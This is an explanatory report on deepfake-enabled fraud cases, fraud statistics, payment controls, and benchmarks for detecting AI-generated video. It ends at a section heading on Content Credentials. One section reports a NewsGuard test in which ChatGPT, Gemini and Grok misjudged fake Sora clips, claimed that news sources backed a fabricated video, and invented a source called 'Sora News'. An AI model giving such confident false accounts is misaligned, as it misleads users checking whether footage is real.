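Banks record every transfer, so the harm from fraud is easier to measure than the effect of a campaign ad, but the records rarely show what software the fraudster used. Many losses that the press calls deepfake fraud involve specialist software, such as programs that clone a voice or swap the face in a webcam picture while the user talks. A video generator such as Veo 3 produces a finished clip and cannot hold a conversation. OpenAI's and Google's screening layers do not protect against fraudsters who use other tools.

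### The Arup video call

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering firm with more than 18,000 staff, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The message said the company had to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, Fortune (2024) reported.

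A video meeting seems to have persuaded the victim. He saw what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The Standard reported that four to six staff were in the meeting. The supposed officer mostly gave instructions and ended the meeting in a hurry. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that, according to a police superintendent, the fraudsters had impersonated everyone on the call except the victim.

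The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week. The company lost HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million. Police received a report on 29 January.

The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, reports that police believed the fraudsters had prepared the whole meeting in advance from public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice. The employee was watching a recording, so nobody on the screen could respond to him. The fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. The video therefore played a fairly small part in the fraud, which was to make an email and some text messages believable.

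An unexpected question would probably have exposed the recording, but few employees interrupt a chief financial officer to check their identity. Calling the officer on a number that Arup already had would have been a less confrontational way to verify the request, and would have worked however good the video was.

Police did not name the software, but it cannot have been ChatGPT's native image generator or Veo 3, which OpenAI and Google released more than a year later. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), because the fraudsters had not broken into any of the company's systems. Greig later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes and was not very convincing. His attempt shows how easily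 a beginner can start, but a fraudster hoping for $25 million could spend longer on a deepfake.

Four months after the Arup case, a fraudster used a similar method against a multinational trading company. A staff member received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be a chief financial officer in Britain and joined a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes. Police believed the fraudster had altered public videos and played them during the meeting. The company lost nearly HK$4 million.

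### A fake chief executive, then a fake lawyer

In the largest recent case, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment on 5 November 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) accuses Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of taking part in a scheme that took $129 million from companies. Police in Spain and Britain arrested them between June and September. The United States has asked for their extradition, and no court has tested the allegations.

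"Super intelligence" is the department's own term, and most news reports call the technology AI. The release doesn't name the tools, as Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out. It also doesn't specify how often the callers imitated a voice, a face or both. A headline such as Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) is therefore more specific about the method than the prosecutors were. The figure in that headline is apparently in Australian dollars. Live voice cloning or face-swapping would suit the calls the prosecutors describe much better than a general assistant would.

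Prosecutors say a caller first posed as the target company's chief executive and asked an employee for help with a confidential deal. The caller then told the employee to contact the deal's supposed lawyers at a large international firm. They were also impostors, and one eventually told the employee to wire the money. Prosecutors allege that Soall mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call", with lines meant to stop employees from discussing the matter with colleagues.

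The second impostor makes this scheme cleverer than the Arup fraud. An employee who doubted the chief executive could be reassured by a supposed lawyer from a well-known firm, and might well treat that conversation as a check. But if the caller supplied the lawyer's contact details, the fraudsters controlled both the request and the check. In *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026), the fake lawyer's best line is "a reason not to ask anyone". Brinsa is right to emphasise secrecy, because some deals are confidential and a loyal employee has good reason to keep quiet about them.

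The release lists losses for six victims, including hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island and a pet food company in Florida. The losses range from $2.7 million to $11.6 million and add up to $31.9 million, about a quarter of the alleged total. The money went to accounts in nine countries, and the conspirators then converted it into cryptocurrency, which prosecutors say was meant to hide its origin.

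### A finance minister who recommends an investment

An investment advertisement with a fabricated celebrity or official can be recorded in advance because it doesn't involve a live conversation. Someone could make one with voice-cloning and lip-sync software, or with a general video generator that costs a few dollars a minute. The finished clip often contains no sign of which method they used.

According to CaraComp's *Deepfake Video Scam* (2026), a businessman in Kozhikode, India, trusted a fake video of finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman and then lost about ₹1.45 crore (14.5 million rupees) in 30 payments. CaraComp sells face recognition software and benefits from alarm about fake faces, so its account is weaker evidence than the indictment or the Hong Kong government's answer.

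The number of payments fits the usual course of these frauds, which the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes. The fraudsters move the victim to a private messaging group and then to a fake trading platform, which shows profits that don't exist. They may offer loans so that the victim can invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, they demand taxes and fees, then disappear. The victim may have made the first payment because of the minister's face, but the later payments probably had more to do with the invented profits.

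The businessman could have checked the offer with the ministry, using contact details he found himself. His bank could also have questioned the pattern long before the thirtieth payment, without knowing anything about the video.

A fake advertisement doesn't always lead to a traceable loss. Between November 2023 and May 2024, Hong Kong police learned of 21 deepfake clips online that impersonated officials or celebrities. They had received no report of anyone losing money as a direct result. Platforms removed all 21, which may have helped. But some victims may have lost money weeks later on a trading site and never mentioned the video that had led them there.

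### Receipts, damage photographs and identity documents

General assistants are most useful to fraudsters who need a still picture, such as a fake receipt or a fake photograph of a damaged car. The target is usually an employer, insurer or lender whose staff handle many similar files and look at each only briefly.

It is almost impossible to tell from official figures how common this is. The FBI includes identification documents among the things that scammers generate with AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). However, the bureau's list of crime types does not include false expense or insurance claims. The closest category is identity theft, which had 460 AI-related complaints and $1.6 million in losses in 2025 but covers much more than forged documents.

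Hong Kong police gave a clear account of an older case of AI-assisted identity fraud, though it didn't involve a general assistant. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a group allegedly used stolen identities and an AI face-swapping program to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. Police arrested nine people in August 2023 and described the case as the first involving AI face-swapping that they had solved. The lenders seem to have treated a matching face as proof that the applicant was the person named. The amount was a thousandth of Arup's loss, and the case can't be used to estimate how often people now ask an assistant to make a fake hotel bill.

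### What the official figures count

American and Hong Kong authorities publish large totals for fraud, but most of that fraud has no known connection with AI.

| Authority and category | What it includes | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, all complaints | Internet crime of every kind | $20.9 billion |
| FBI, AI-related | Complaints that contain a reference to AI | $893 million |
| FTC, all fraud | Consumer reports from many sources | About $16 billion |
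| FTC, imposter scams | Fraud by someone posing as a trusted person or organisation | $3.5 billion |
| Hong Kong Police, deception | Deception cases recorded by police | About HK$8.1 billion |

The FBI's figure comes from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, known as IC3. In 2025 the centre tagged 22,364 complaints as AI-related:

$893 million ÷ $20,877 million ≈ 4.3% of all reported losses

The tag requires only that the complaint mention AI. It therefore covers messages written by a chatbot as well as fake faces and voices, and could include an investment scheme that merely promised profits from AI trading. But a victim who never suspected AI would have no reason to mention it, as the FBI notes about investment scams, by far the largest AI-related category.

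| Crime type | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $19.5 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

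The FBI uses the term "business email compromise" for fraud that tricks people into sending money, usually by wire, through hacked or imitated business communications. These include false phone calls and virtual meetings, so the Arup case would count. The AI-related total for 2025 comes from only 135 complaints. The six victims listed in the American indictment together lost slightly more than that total. The comparison is loose, because the alleged scheme ran from 2024 to 2026 and one of the six is British, but it suggests that the FBI's count misses substantial losses.

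In 2025, victims reported losing more than $5 million to distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. This is one of the few figures specific to voice cloning. It is a small part of the $893 million, although warnings about AI often feature such calls.

The crime types listed in the AI chapter of the FBI's report add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million in losses, well short of the totals at the head of the chapter. The chapter puts losses from AI-related complaints involving cryptocurrency at $659 million, while another chapter puts them at $742 million. 2025 was the first year for which the FBI published AI-related losses, so there isn't enough data to calculate a trend yet.

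The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, and reported losses rose by nearly 20%. The agency classifies these scams by whom the fraudster pretends to be, not by the technology used, and part of the increase in government impersonation came from text messages about unpaid road tolls. According to the FTC, people lost about $920 million to government impersonators. The FBI's figure is $798 million, but adding the two would count some victims twice.

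The overlap is hard to remove because one person can complain to both agencies, and because the FTC's database takes reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies. Both totals are also incomplete. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* quotes an FTC official who said reported losses are just a fraction of the real ones.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes an attempt by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, to estimate the rest. The group built on the FBI's data and put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Its figures all seem to use nearly the same multiplier:

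all online crime: $148.2 billion ÷ $20.9 billion ≈ 7.1

AI-enabled fraud: $6.3 billion ÷ $0.893 billion ≈ 7.1

The $6.3 billion figure therefore appears to be based on no separate evidence about AI. It depends on the assumption that victims of AI-enabled fraud report their losses as often as other victims and recognise that AI was used.

#### Growth figures and Hong Kong's police count

Hong Kong Police's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* reports 43,212 deception cases in 2025, down 2.9% from 2024 in the first fall since 2019. Losses fell by 11.3%. From January to May 2026, police recorded 11,565 technology crimes with losses of HK$2.07 billion, and no deepfake-related scams, according to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026).

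In a question that the government answered in 2024, a Hong Kong legislator cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold increase in deepfake scams in the city over one year. Police had by then recorded three cases since they began keeping separate statistics in 2023.

Such growth figures often come from companies that sell identity checks and count suspicious attempts among their own customers. A tenfold increase can mean a rise from one to ten, and an attempt that software blocked caused no loss. The customers may also have changed between years. A growth rate is weak evidence of harm without the starting number, the definition of a suspicious attempt and the losses.

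The police count, by contrast, can be too low, because officers can record a deepfake only if they or the victim recognise one, and a voice on an ordinary phone call usually leaves nothing to examine. Police may have missed some cases in the five months when they recorded none, but a count of zero is still hard to reconcile with the idea that deepfakes now account for most fraud in a city where one of the best-known cases took place.

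### Controls that work without spotting the fake

Hong Kong police advise people on a suspicious video call to ask the other person to turn their head, and to test them with questions. Either test would probably have exposed the recording in the Arup case. Both are less reliable against software that generates a fake face live, because the impostor can answer questions and more advanced software handles movement better. Deepfake detectors also make errors. Companies and families can instead use checks that don't depend on whether the face is real.

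#### Calling back on a known number

An employee can check a request by ending the call and contacting the supposed sender on a number from the company's own records. ThePrint lists call-backs to pre-verified numbers among recommended practices, along with agreed "safe words" for sensitive conversations. A safe word can also help families worried about fake distress calls, as long as nobody reveals it to a caller who asks for a hint.

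The call-back number must not come from the person under suspicion. In the American indictment, the employees spoke to a second person, but the fraudsters had told them whom to contact. Looking up the law firm independently and asking for the lawyer through its switchboard would have bypassed the fraudsters' contact. A call-back can still fail if a criminal has taken over the real person's phone, so a company should not rely on it alone for large sums.

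#### A second approver

Requiring another employee to approve a large payment helps only if that person checks it independently:

chance that both approve = chance that the first approves × chance that the second approves, given that the first did

Suppose a good impostor deceives one employee in ten, and a fraudulent request needs two approvals. If the second approver checks the request independently and is equally likely to be deceived, the fraud succeeds one time in a hundred. If the second approver trusts a colleague who says "I saw the chief financial officer on video", the chance stays close to one in ten.

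The second person should therefore not join the same call or take the supporting documents from the first person. Company rules should also state that no deal is too confidential for the approver to know about. An employee told to keep the payment secret from the approver then has a reason to stop, and can refuse without appearing to doubt the boss.

#### Delaying the payment

Delaying a payment gives the employee time to reconsider it and the bank time to stop it. Arup's employee made his 15 transfers over about a week, so holding each large payment to a new account for a day or two could have limited the loss, if somebody had checked it in that time.

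Delay also helps after the money has left. When the FBI learns of a fraudulent transfer quickly enough, its recovery team asks banks to freeze the funds. It did this in 3,900 incidents in 2025:

$679 million frozen ÷ $1,164 million in attempted theft ≈ 58%

That rate applies only to cases in which the team began the process. The frozen money equaled about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year, and frozen money may not be returned. Money is harder to recover once fraudsters have turned it into cryptocurrency, as the defendants in the American case allegedly did.

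In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a fraudster. The FBI had flagged the receiving account a month earlier in another case, so the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. The instructions were false, and the sending bank recalled the wire. The FBI doesn't say that this fraud involved AI, but the same check would have worked on one that began with a cloned voice.

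Investment fraud needs a different kind of interruption, because the victim wants to pay and may resent the delay. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom didn't know they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million. A similar scheme run by police and banks in Hong Kong prevented 7,987 frauds between May 2023 and March 2026 and saved more than HK$780 million, according to the Hong Kong government. Both schemes identify victims from complaints or other signs of fraud, so they don't require anyone to judge whether a video is genuine.

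#### Checking the issuer's records

Checking a document with the organisation that supposedly issued it is the equivalent of a call-back. An employer can compare a hotel receipt with the company card statement or ask the hotel if the booking exists. A lender can check an identity document against the issuing authority's records, where the law allows it, and contact the named person using details it already holds. These checks would work equally well however convincing the forgery looked.

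But a valid document number proves only that the document exists. The Hong Kong group allegedly used real people's identities, so the names and numbers might well have matched official records. A lender also has to confirm that the document belongs to the applicant, and seeing a face on a screen is no longer enough to do that.

A photograph of damage has no issuer who can confirm it, so an insurer has to check that the damage happened, through an inspection, a repairer's report or a record from before the claim. Inspecting every cracked phone would cost more than the fraud it prevented. Insurers can reserve inspections for large claims and a random sample of small ones, so that claimants can't be sure a small claim will go unchecked.

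## Detecting generated video with sound: what the benchmarks show

A journalist with an anonymous clip often has nobody who can verify it, and a detector has to work from the clip alone. Detectors separate real video from synthetic almost perfectly when the fakes come from a generator they trained on. With other generators, their scores range from excellent to worse than guessing, and analyzing the soundtrack has so far helped little.

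### What a detector looks for

The decoder that turns a generator's compressed clip into frames can leave faint, regular patterns in the pixels. Zhang and Wan (2026), in *SpecSem-Net*, search for them with a Fourier transform, which separates coarse patterns from fine ones. Their program deletes the coarse patterns, which carry shapes and colours, and passes the fine texture to a neural network. Hair and leaves also have fine texture, so a second network processes the unfiltered frame and helps the first discount texture that belongs to the scene.

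Other detectors look for errors in motion. One called D3 measures how much the change between frames itself changes:

(frame 3 − frame 2) − (frame 2 − frame 1)

Generated motion tends to fluctuate differently from filmed motion, but some errors are much cruder. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Sora 2 clip in which a tomato keeps its shape after a knife slices it, and another in which the knife passes into the cook's hand.

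When a video has sound, detectors can also compare the sound with the picture. LipFD, for example, checks whether the lips move in time with the speech, while AVFF learns which sounds and pictures normally go together.

Finally, a multimodal model, which accepts video as well as text, can reason about a clip in words. It may detect a logo or an impossible event, and it gives reasons that a person can check, though these can sound plausible even when its answer is wrong.

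### Cues that needed a pasted face

Many older detectors were trained on videos with swapped faces or redrawn mouths. In these videos, software produced all or part of the face and a camera recorded the rest of the frame, so the edges, lighting or texture may not match. Cloned speech added to existing footage can also drift out of sync with the lips.

A fully generated scene has no such join, because the same decoder renders both the face and the background. Generating audio and video together also removes much of the mismatch between voice and lips. These cues may still help identify a poorly generated clip, but they are no longer reliable for detection.

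In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine detectors could identify generated video from the picture alone. They collected 271 genuine clips, each showing one person speaking, and made 2,420 imitations with seven recent generators, including Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Grok Imagine. All the clips were silent and five seconds long. The detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces.

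They scored the detectors by AUROC, the usual measure in this field:

AUROC = chance that a random synthetic clip gets a higher "fake" score than a random genuine one

A detector that guesses would score about 50%, and one that perfectly separates real from fake would score 100%. The detector DFD-FCG scored 94.3% on a collection of face swaps and talking faces but 49.8% on the new clips. It scored only 29.6% on the clips from Veo 3.1, so it usually rated the fake as more genuine than the real recording. The best of the nine detectors, GenD-PE, fell from 89.9% to 69.7%.

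Old training data explains much of this. When Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips from one open-weight generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its score on Veo 3.1 rose from 76.6% to 95.6%, although it had never been trained on Veo clips. But training on Wan 2.2 instead barely changed the average across generators, and training on LTX 2.3 lowered it, and nobody can yet predict which generator's clips will improve a detector.

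Deepfake-Eval-2024, an earlier collection of deepfakes from social media, had shown that academic tests no longer resembled what people were posting.

### Familiar and unfamiliar generators

Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) introduce AIGVDBench, the broadest of the recent benchmarks, in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*. They chose 20,000 genuine videos with a balanced mix of subjects and used their descriptions as prompts for 20 open-weight generators, counting different modes of the same model separately. They added 2,000 clips from each of 11 mostly closed systems, such as Sora, Kling and Runway's Gen-3. The benchmark contains more than 440,000 videos, all without sound. Veo 3 and Sora 2 are missing because of regional restrictions and the work involved.

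Ma and colleagues tested 33 detectors. Eleven were vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or video. The other 22 were trained on real videos and clips from a single generator, Open-Sora. On new Open-Sora clips, 20 of the 22 had an AUROC above 99%. The table shows how six of them performed on other clips.

| Detector | Open-Sora (familiar) | 19 unseen open-weight generators | 11 mostly closed generators |
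|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeLens | 100% | 91.4% | 85.0% |
| Effort | 100% | 86.8% | 94.1% |
| CNNSpot | 100% | 84.9% | 70.6% |
| I3D | 100% | 82.1% | 61.2% |
| TimeSformer | 100% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| NPR | 100% | 67.2% | 52.4% |

A buyer who saw only the results on familiar generators could not tell Effort from NPR, which is close to useless on closed generators. The averages also hide large differences between generators. Effort scored 99.9% on one unseen generator and 58.3% on another. Better generators were not always harder to detect, so a detector's success on low-quality clips does not predict its success on high-quality ones, or the reverse.

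The vision-language models did little better than chance on clips from open-weight generators, where the best, InternVL, was right 55.5% of the time. DeepSeek-VL2 was right on 75.4% of clips from closed generators but only 51.5% of those from open-weight ones. Some of the closed-generator clips came from official demonstrations and users' posts, so the model may have picked up differences that have little to do with whether a video is real.

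The table may also overstate how well some methods perform. When another team retrained ForgeLens with its official code for a November 2026 paper, it scored 74.1% on the open-weight generators and 65.0% on the closed ones. Effort, also retrained, did much better at 84.3% and 92.5%, but it scored only 70.4% on the newer clips in DF26.

Zhang and Wan report better results for texture analysis. They trained their detector on three open-weight generators and tested it on clips from Wan, Kling, Veo, Sora and Hailuo, where it was right 87.3% of the time, but an ordinary image classifier with the same training reached 79.5%. All the genuine videos came from one older collection, so both scores may partly reflect differences in the footage rather than traces of AI.

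### Clips in which picture, sound or both are fake

For clips with sound, Hu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *MVAD*, assembled 121,000 videos. About half are genuine. The fakes come from 23 generation methods, including Sora 2, Veo 3, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, and fall into three groups:

- generated picture and generated sound: 22,200 clips
- generated picture with real sound: 9,800 clips
- real picture with generated sound: 28,000 clips

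They cover people, animals, objects and scenery, in realistic and anime styles, while most earlier collections with sound contained only faces and voices.

Hu and colleagues trained each detector on one generation method per group and tested it on others. These are the average accuracies of the three detectors that use sound.

| Detector | Both generated (trained on Sora 2) | Only picture generated (trained on HuMo) | Only sound generated (trained on one sound generator) |
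|---|---|---|---|
| LipFD | 66.2% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| AVFF | 44.9% | 48.0% | 75.5% |
| AVH-Align | 32.5% | 50.0% | 46.6% |

The detectors X-CLIP, D3 and DeMamba, which use only the picture, averaged between 48% and 56% in the first two groups. They cannot detect fakes in the third group, because the picture there is real.

High catch rates in these results can be misleading. D3 flagged every clip from the generator Vidu Q2, but only about 51% of the clips it flagged in that test were generated, so it must have flagged nearly all the genuine clips as well.

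LipFD did best when both picture and sound were generated, which suggests that generating them together still leaves some mismatch that a detector can use. AVFF did best when generated sound was added to a real picture, which is closer to the older kind of forgery. Neither detector did well on both types of clip. After training on clips in which only the picture or only the sound was fake, the best detector was right 59.2% of the time on clips in which both were fake. Hu and colleagues do not report scores on the generators each detector was trained on, so their results do not show how much accuracy the detectors lost on new ones.

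### Whether sound helps

Wang and colleagues chose ASMR videos, in which close-up sounds such as tapping, cutting and whispering give some viewers a pleasant tingle. Slight errors in timing or texture are easy to notice in these videos. The researchers cut 1,500 genuine clips from popular YouTube videos and generated 2,235 fakes from the genuine clips' descriptions and opening frames. They asked eleven multimodal models whether clips were real.

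The researchers compared results with and without sound for two of these models, on clips from the two generators that supplied it.

| Model | Veo 3.1 Fast, silent | Veo 3.1 Fast, with sound | Sora 2, silent | Sora 2, with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.7% | 52.6% | 87.6% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.6% | 56.0% | 84.5% | 87.7% |

Sound improved detection by about five points on average. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified a silent Veo clip of a black sphere melting into liquid as genuine, citing the realistic way the liquid spread. It changed its answer when the soundtrack was included. But even the better result on Veo's clips is close to guessing.

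Models scored high on Sora 2 clips because the clips carried a visible watermark. After the researchers removed it, one model's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 53.4%, and the average drop was about 30 points. Sora's soundtracks also often contained human speech where the scene called for the sound of cutting or tapping. That error wouldn't show in a news clip with a presenter, where speech is expected.

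*MOZAIC* (2026), a benchmark from November, gives less reason to expect sound to help. It tested whether five multimodal models could tell which parts of a clip were fake, first with sound and then without. Removing the sound changed their accuracy by at most 3.5 points, and three of the five did better without it. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash made clear use of the picture, which it judged correctly 64.0% of the time with sound and 59.4% without. None of the five reliably noticed a fake soundtrack when a picture accompanied it.

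Sound contains useful evidence, as LipFD's results suggest, but general models make poor use of it and real-looking pictures may distract them from it.

### A rhythm in the frames

The newest method, described in *VAE Rhythm* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a trace that viewers can't see, left by the way most video generators compress frames over time. The generator's autoencoder usually stores the first frame alone and then packs each group of four frames into one compressed unit. The decoder doesn't restore all four positions in a group equally well, so quality rises and falls slightly every four frames. A camera records each frame separately and doesn't produce this cycle.

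To find the cycle without access to the generator, the researchers take a public autoencoder and proceed as follows:

1. Compress and restore a short stretch of the clip, usually 13 frames, and measure the error in each frame.
2. Move the starting point forward by one frame and repeat, for 24 starting points in all.
3. Subtract each frame's average error across all the stretches that contain it, so that a complicated frame does not count as a badly restored one.
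4. Average what remains for each starting point, and measure how much of its variation repeats at a regular interval.

The autoencoder restores a clip with less error when its frame groups line up with the clip's original groups. For a generator that groups frames in fours, this happens at every fourth starting point.

Sun and colleagues scanned clips from 39 versions of 31 generators. The rhythm was significantly stronger than in genuine video for 30 of the 36 versions they could compare directly. Passing genuine clips through an autoencoder also created the rhythm, while re-encoding others with ordinary H.264 compression did not, which is good evidence that the decoder causes it.

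The rhythm alone, without any training, gave an AUROC of 76.2% on DF26, better than all 15 detectors that the researchers retrained for comparison. Results varied widely by generator. The AUROC was 90.4% for Sora's clips. For Veo 3.1's clips, it was only 57.9% when the researchers scanned them at 480 pixels on the short side, and 73.4% at 720. It was below 50% for clips from the older generators Gen-2 and Pika.

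The team also built a full detector, CaDet. Its training data includes pairs of a genuine clip and the same clip passed through an autoencoder. Both clips then undergo the same resizing and compression, so the network can only tell them apart by the effects of the autoencoder's decoding. A separate part of CaDet learns from ordinary generated clips.

| Test | Best retrained rival | CaDet |
|---|---|---|
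| AIGVDBench, 19 unseen open-weight generators | 84.9% | 93.6% |
| AIGVDBench, closed generators | 92.5% | 95.8% |
| Three closed generators from 2026 | 86.4% | 88.3% |
| DF26 | 70.4% | 78.5% |

Adding the rhythm score raised the DF26 result to 85.2%. A version of CaDet trained on no generated clips did almost as well on AIGVDBench, with averages of 90.9% and 91.9%. However, it scored 51.3% on the four commercial generators in DF26, so the trace alone is not yet enough to detect video from the systems people are most likely to use.

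Sun and colleagues expect the rhythm to last because viewers don't notice it, so developers have no reason to remove it. That holds for a company trying to please its customers, but a forger who has read the paper has a reason to remove it, and future generators may use different autoencoders. The rhythm also shows only how software processed the pixels, so a harmless AI edit that passes a genuine video through such an autoencoder could create it, and a genuine video with a cloned voice would not have it.

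### After compression and copying

A clip on social media has usually lost detail before anyone checks it. Ma and colleagues put all their videos into the same format, which prevents detectors from using file type to identify generated videos, but this does not test how further copying affects detection.

Hu and colleagues tested four changes to the clips, including H.264 compression, the common format for online video. LipFD's accuracy on fully generated clips was 66.2% both before and after compression, while random noise cut the share of those clips that AVFF caught from 48% to about 1%. These scores do not support the researchers' description of compression as the most harmful of the four changes.

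The rhythm in Sun and colleagues' test changed little under moderate compression, and detection based on it stayed above chance after they shrank the picture or added frames. Stronger compression or a scene with little movement can weaken the rhythm. On another benchmark, where the genuine videos had been reduced to 256 pixels and 16 frames a second, every method they tried did badly.

These tests mostly apply one change at a time. Detection is harder when someone films a clip off a television screen, crops it and forwards it through two apps, as happened to some of the false pictures from Venezuela.

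### How well people do

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of how accurately people identify generated video. In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Every generated clip had a genuine counterpart on the same topic, but nobody saw both. Participants were right 62.5% of the time.

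*Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) reports that earlier studies found viewers overestimate their ability to spot fakes. Its own participants predicted their scores almost exactly on average, but ranked themselves 12.8 percentile points too high relative to other people. Those who were too certain about individual clips were also more willing to share them, though the study doesn't show that certainty caused the sharing.

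Two smaller studies found similar results. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people averaged 60% accuracy. In a study by Shykula and colleagues, an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, correctly identified 76.0% of the genuine clips but only 52.6% of the generated ones, an average of 64.3%.

The volunteers identified 76.5% of the Grok Imagine clips as fake, 47.5% of the Veo 3.1 clips, and 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 had built from the opening frame of a real video. They also called 24.0% of genuine clips fake, so they could not tell the LTX clips from real ones. Several detectors did comparatively well on those same LTX clips, with AUROCs around 80%. People and software evidently use different evidence, which is a good reason to use both.

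Wang and colleagues report a much higher human score, 89.1%, against 76.3% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro. Their ten judges heard the sound whenever a clip had any, but they did not also judge silent versions, so it is unclear whether sound explains the higher score. Close-ups of hands and knives also show physical errors that a video of someone talking would not. The sample was probably very small, since the published scores are consistent with ten fakes from each generator and 40 genuine clips, seven of which people wrongly rejected.

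### Assistants asked about Sora clips

Many people check a video by asking the assistant they already use instead of looking for a detector. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested how well this works for NewsGuard in January 2026. They made 20 videos of false claims with Sora and used a free tool to remove the visible watermark from a copy of each. They uploaded both versions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and asked about each one, "is this real" and "is this AI-generated".

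| Assistant | Failed without watermark | Failed with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

A refusal to answer counted as a failure because it did not tell the user that the clip was fake, but most failures were more harmful. ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources supported a fabricated video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. Grok detected the watermark on another clip but attributed it to "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

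OpenAI's spokesperson told Chomnalez and Marchl that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. ChatGPT's responses included this limitation in only 2.5% of the tests. The analysts also removed the visible marks from five images made by Google's own generator, and Gemini recognised all five, but Google attributes this to its invisible watermark.

NewsGuard did not name the model versions, and The Decoder presumed that ChatGPT was running GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. The test also included no genuine clips, so an assistant that answered "fake" every time would have had a perfect score. Without a false positive rate, higher scores in future tests will be weak evidence of better detection.

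### One million clips

As with Sora's filters, most alarms can be false when the clips a program looks for are rare. Suppose a platform receives a million clips, of which 1% are synthetic, and its detector catches 95% of fakes with a false positive rate of 5%:

synthetic clips flagged: 10,000 × 95% = 9,500

genuine clips flagged: 990,000 × 5% = 49,500

share of alarms that are right: 9,500 ÷ (9,500 + 49,500) ≈ 16%

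About five in six alarms are false, even though the detector correctly classifies 95% of fakes and 95% of genuine clips. This hypothetical detector is far better than those in DF26. When GenD-PE was set to miss fakes and flag genuine clips at the same rate, that rate was 35.9%. It would then flag 6,410 fakes and 355,410 genuine clips, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

A platform that deleted every clip flagged by the better detector would remove 49,500 genuine videos along with 9,500 fakes. Some of the genuine videos might be evidence of real violence, and wrongly flagging them as fake would help anyone who wanted to dismiss them.

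The same detector is useful for deciding which clips people should check first. The clips it flags make up only 5.9% of the total but include 95% of the fakes. A reviewer would find about one fake in every six flagged clips, compared with one in a hundred in a random selection. The reviewer can then look for the original footage, check the location or contact the person who posted the clip.

The detector is also more useful to people checking clips that are already under suspicion. If half of the 1,000 clips sent to a fact-checking desk are synthetic, it flags 475 fakes and 25 genuine clips, so 95% of the clips it flags are fake. This assumes its error rates stay the same, but they may change if the desk receives mostly compressed copies or clips from new generators.

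A platform with few reviewers can require a higher score before flagging a clip. If that cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and the catch rate to 50%, the detector would flag 5,000 fakes and 990 genuine clips from the original million, so about 83% of flagged clips would be fake. Buyers should ask for results at such a strict setting, because AUROC summarises performance across all settings and can be high even when performance at this one is poor.

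A clip that the detector doesn't flag can still be fake. At the original setting, 500 fakes would pass along with 940,500 genuine clips, or about one in every 1,900 clips that pass. That is a low rate for a platform deciding what to review, but if the platform put a "verified as real" badge on every clip that passed, it would also be labeling those 500 fakes as real.

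## Content Credentials and SynthID: marking where media came from

The company that generates a file knows its origin and can record it in the file, whereas a detector has to infer the origin from the content. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a photograph of a flooded underground station. Before delivering the picture, OpenAI attaches Content Credentials to the file and hides Google's SynthID watermark in the pixels. The user posts the picture on a social network, someone forwards a screenshot of it, and a reader in another city wonders if the station is really flooded. By then some of the marks may be gone, and the reader may never find out about any that remain.

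### A signed record of the file's history

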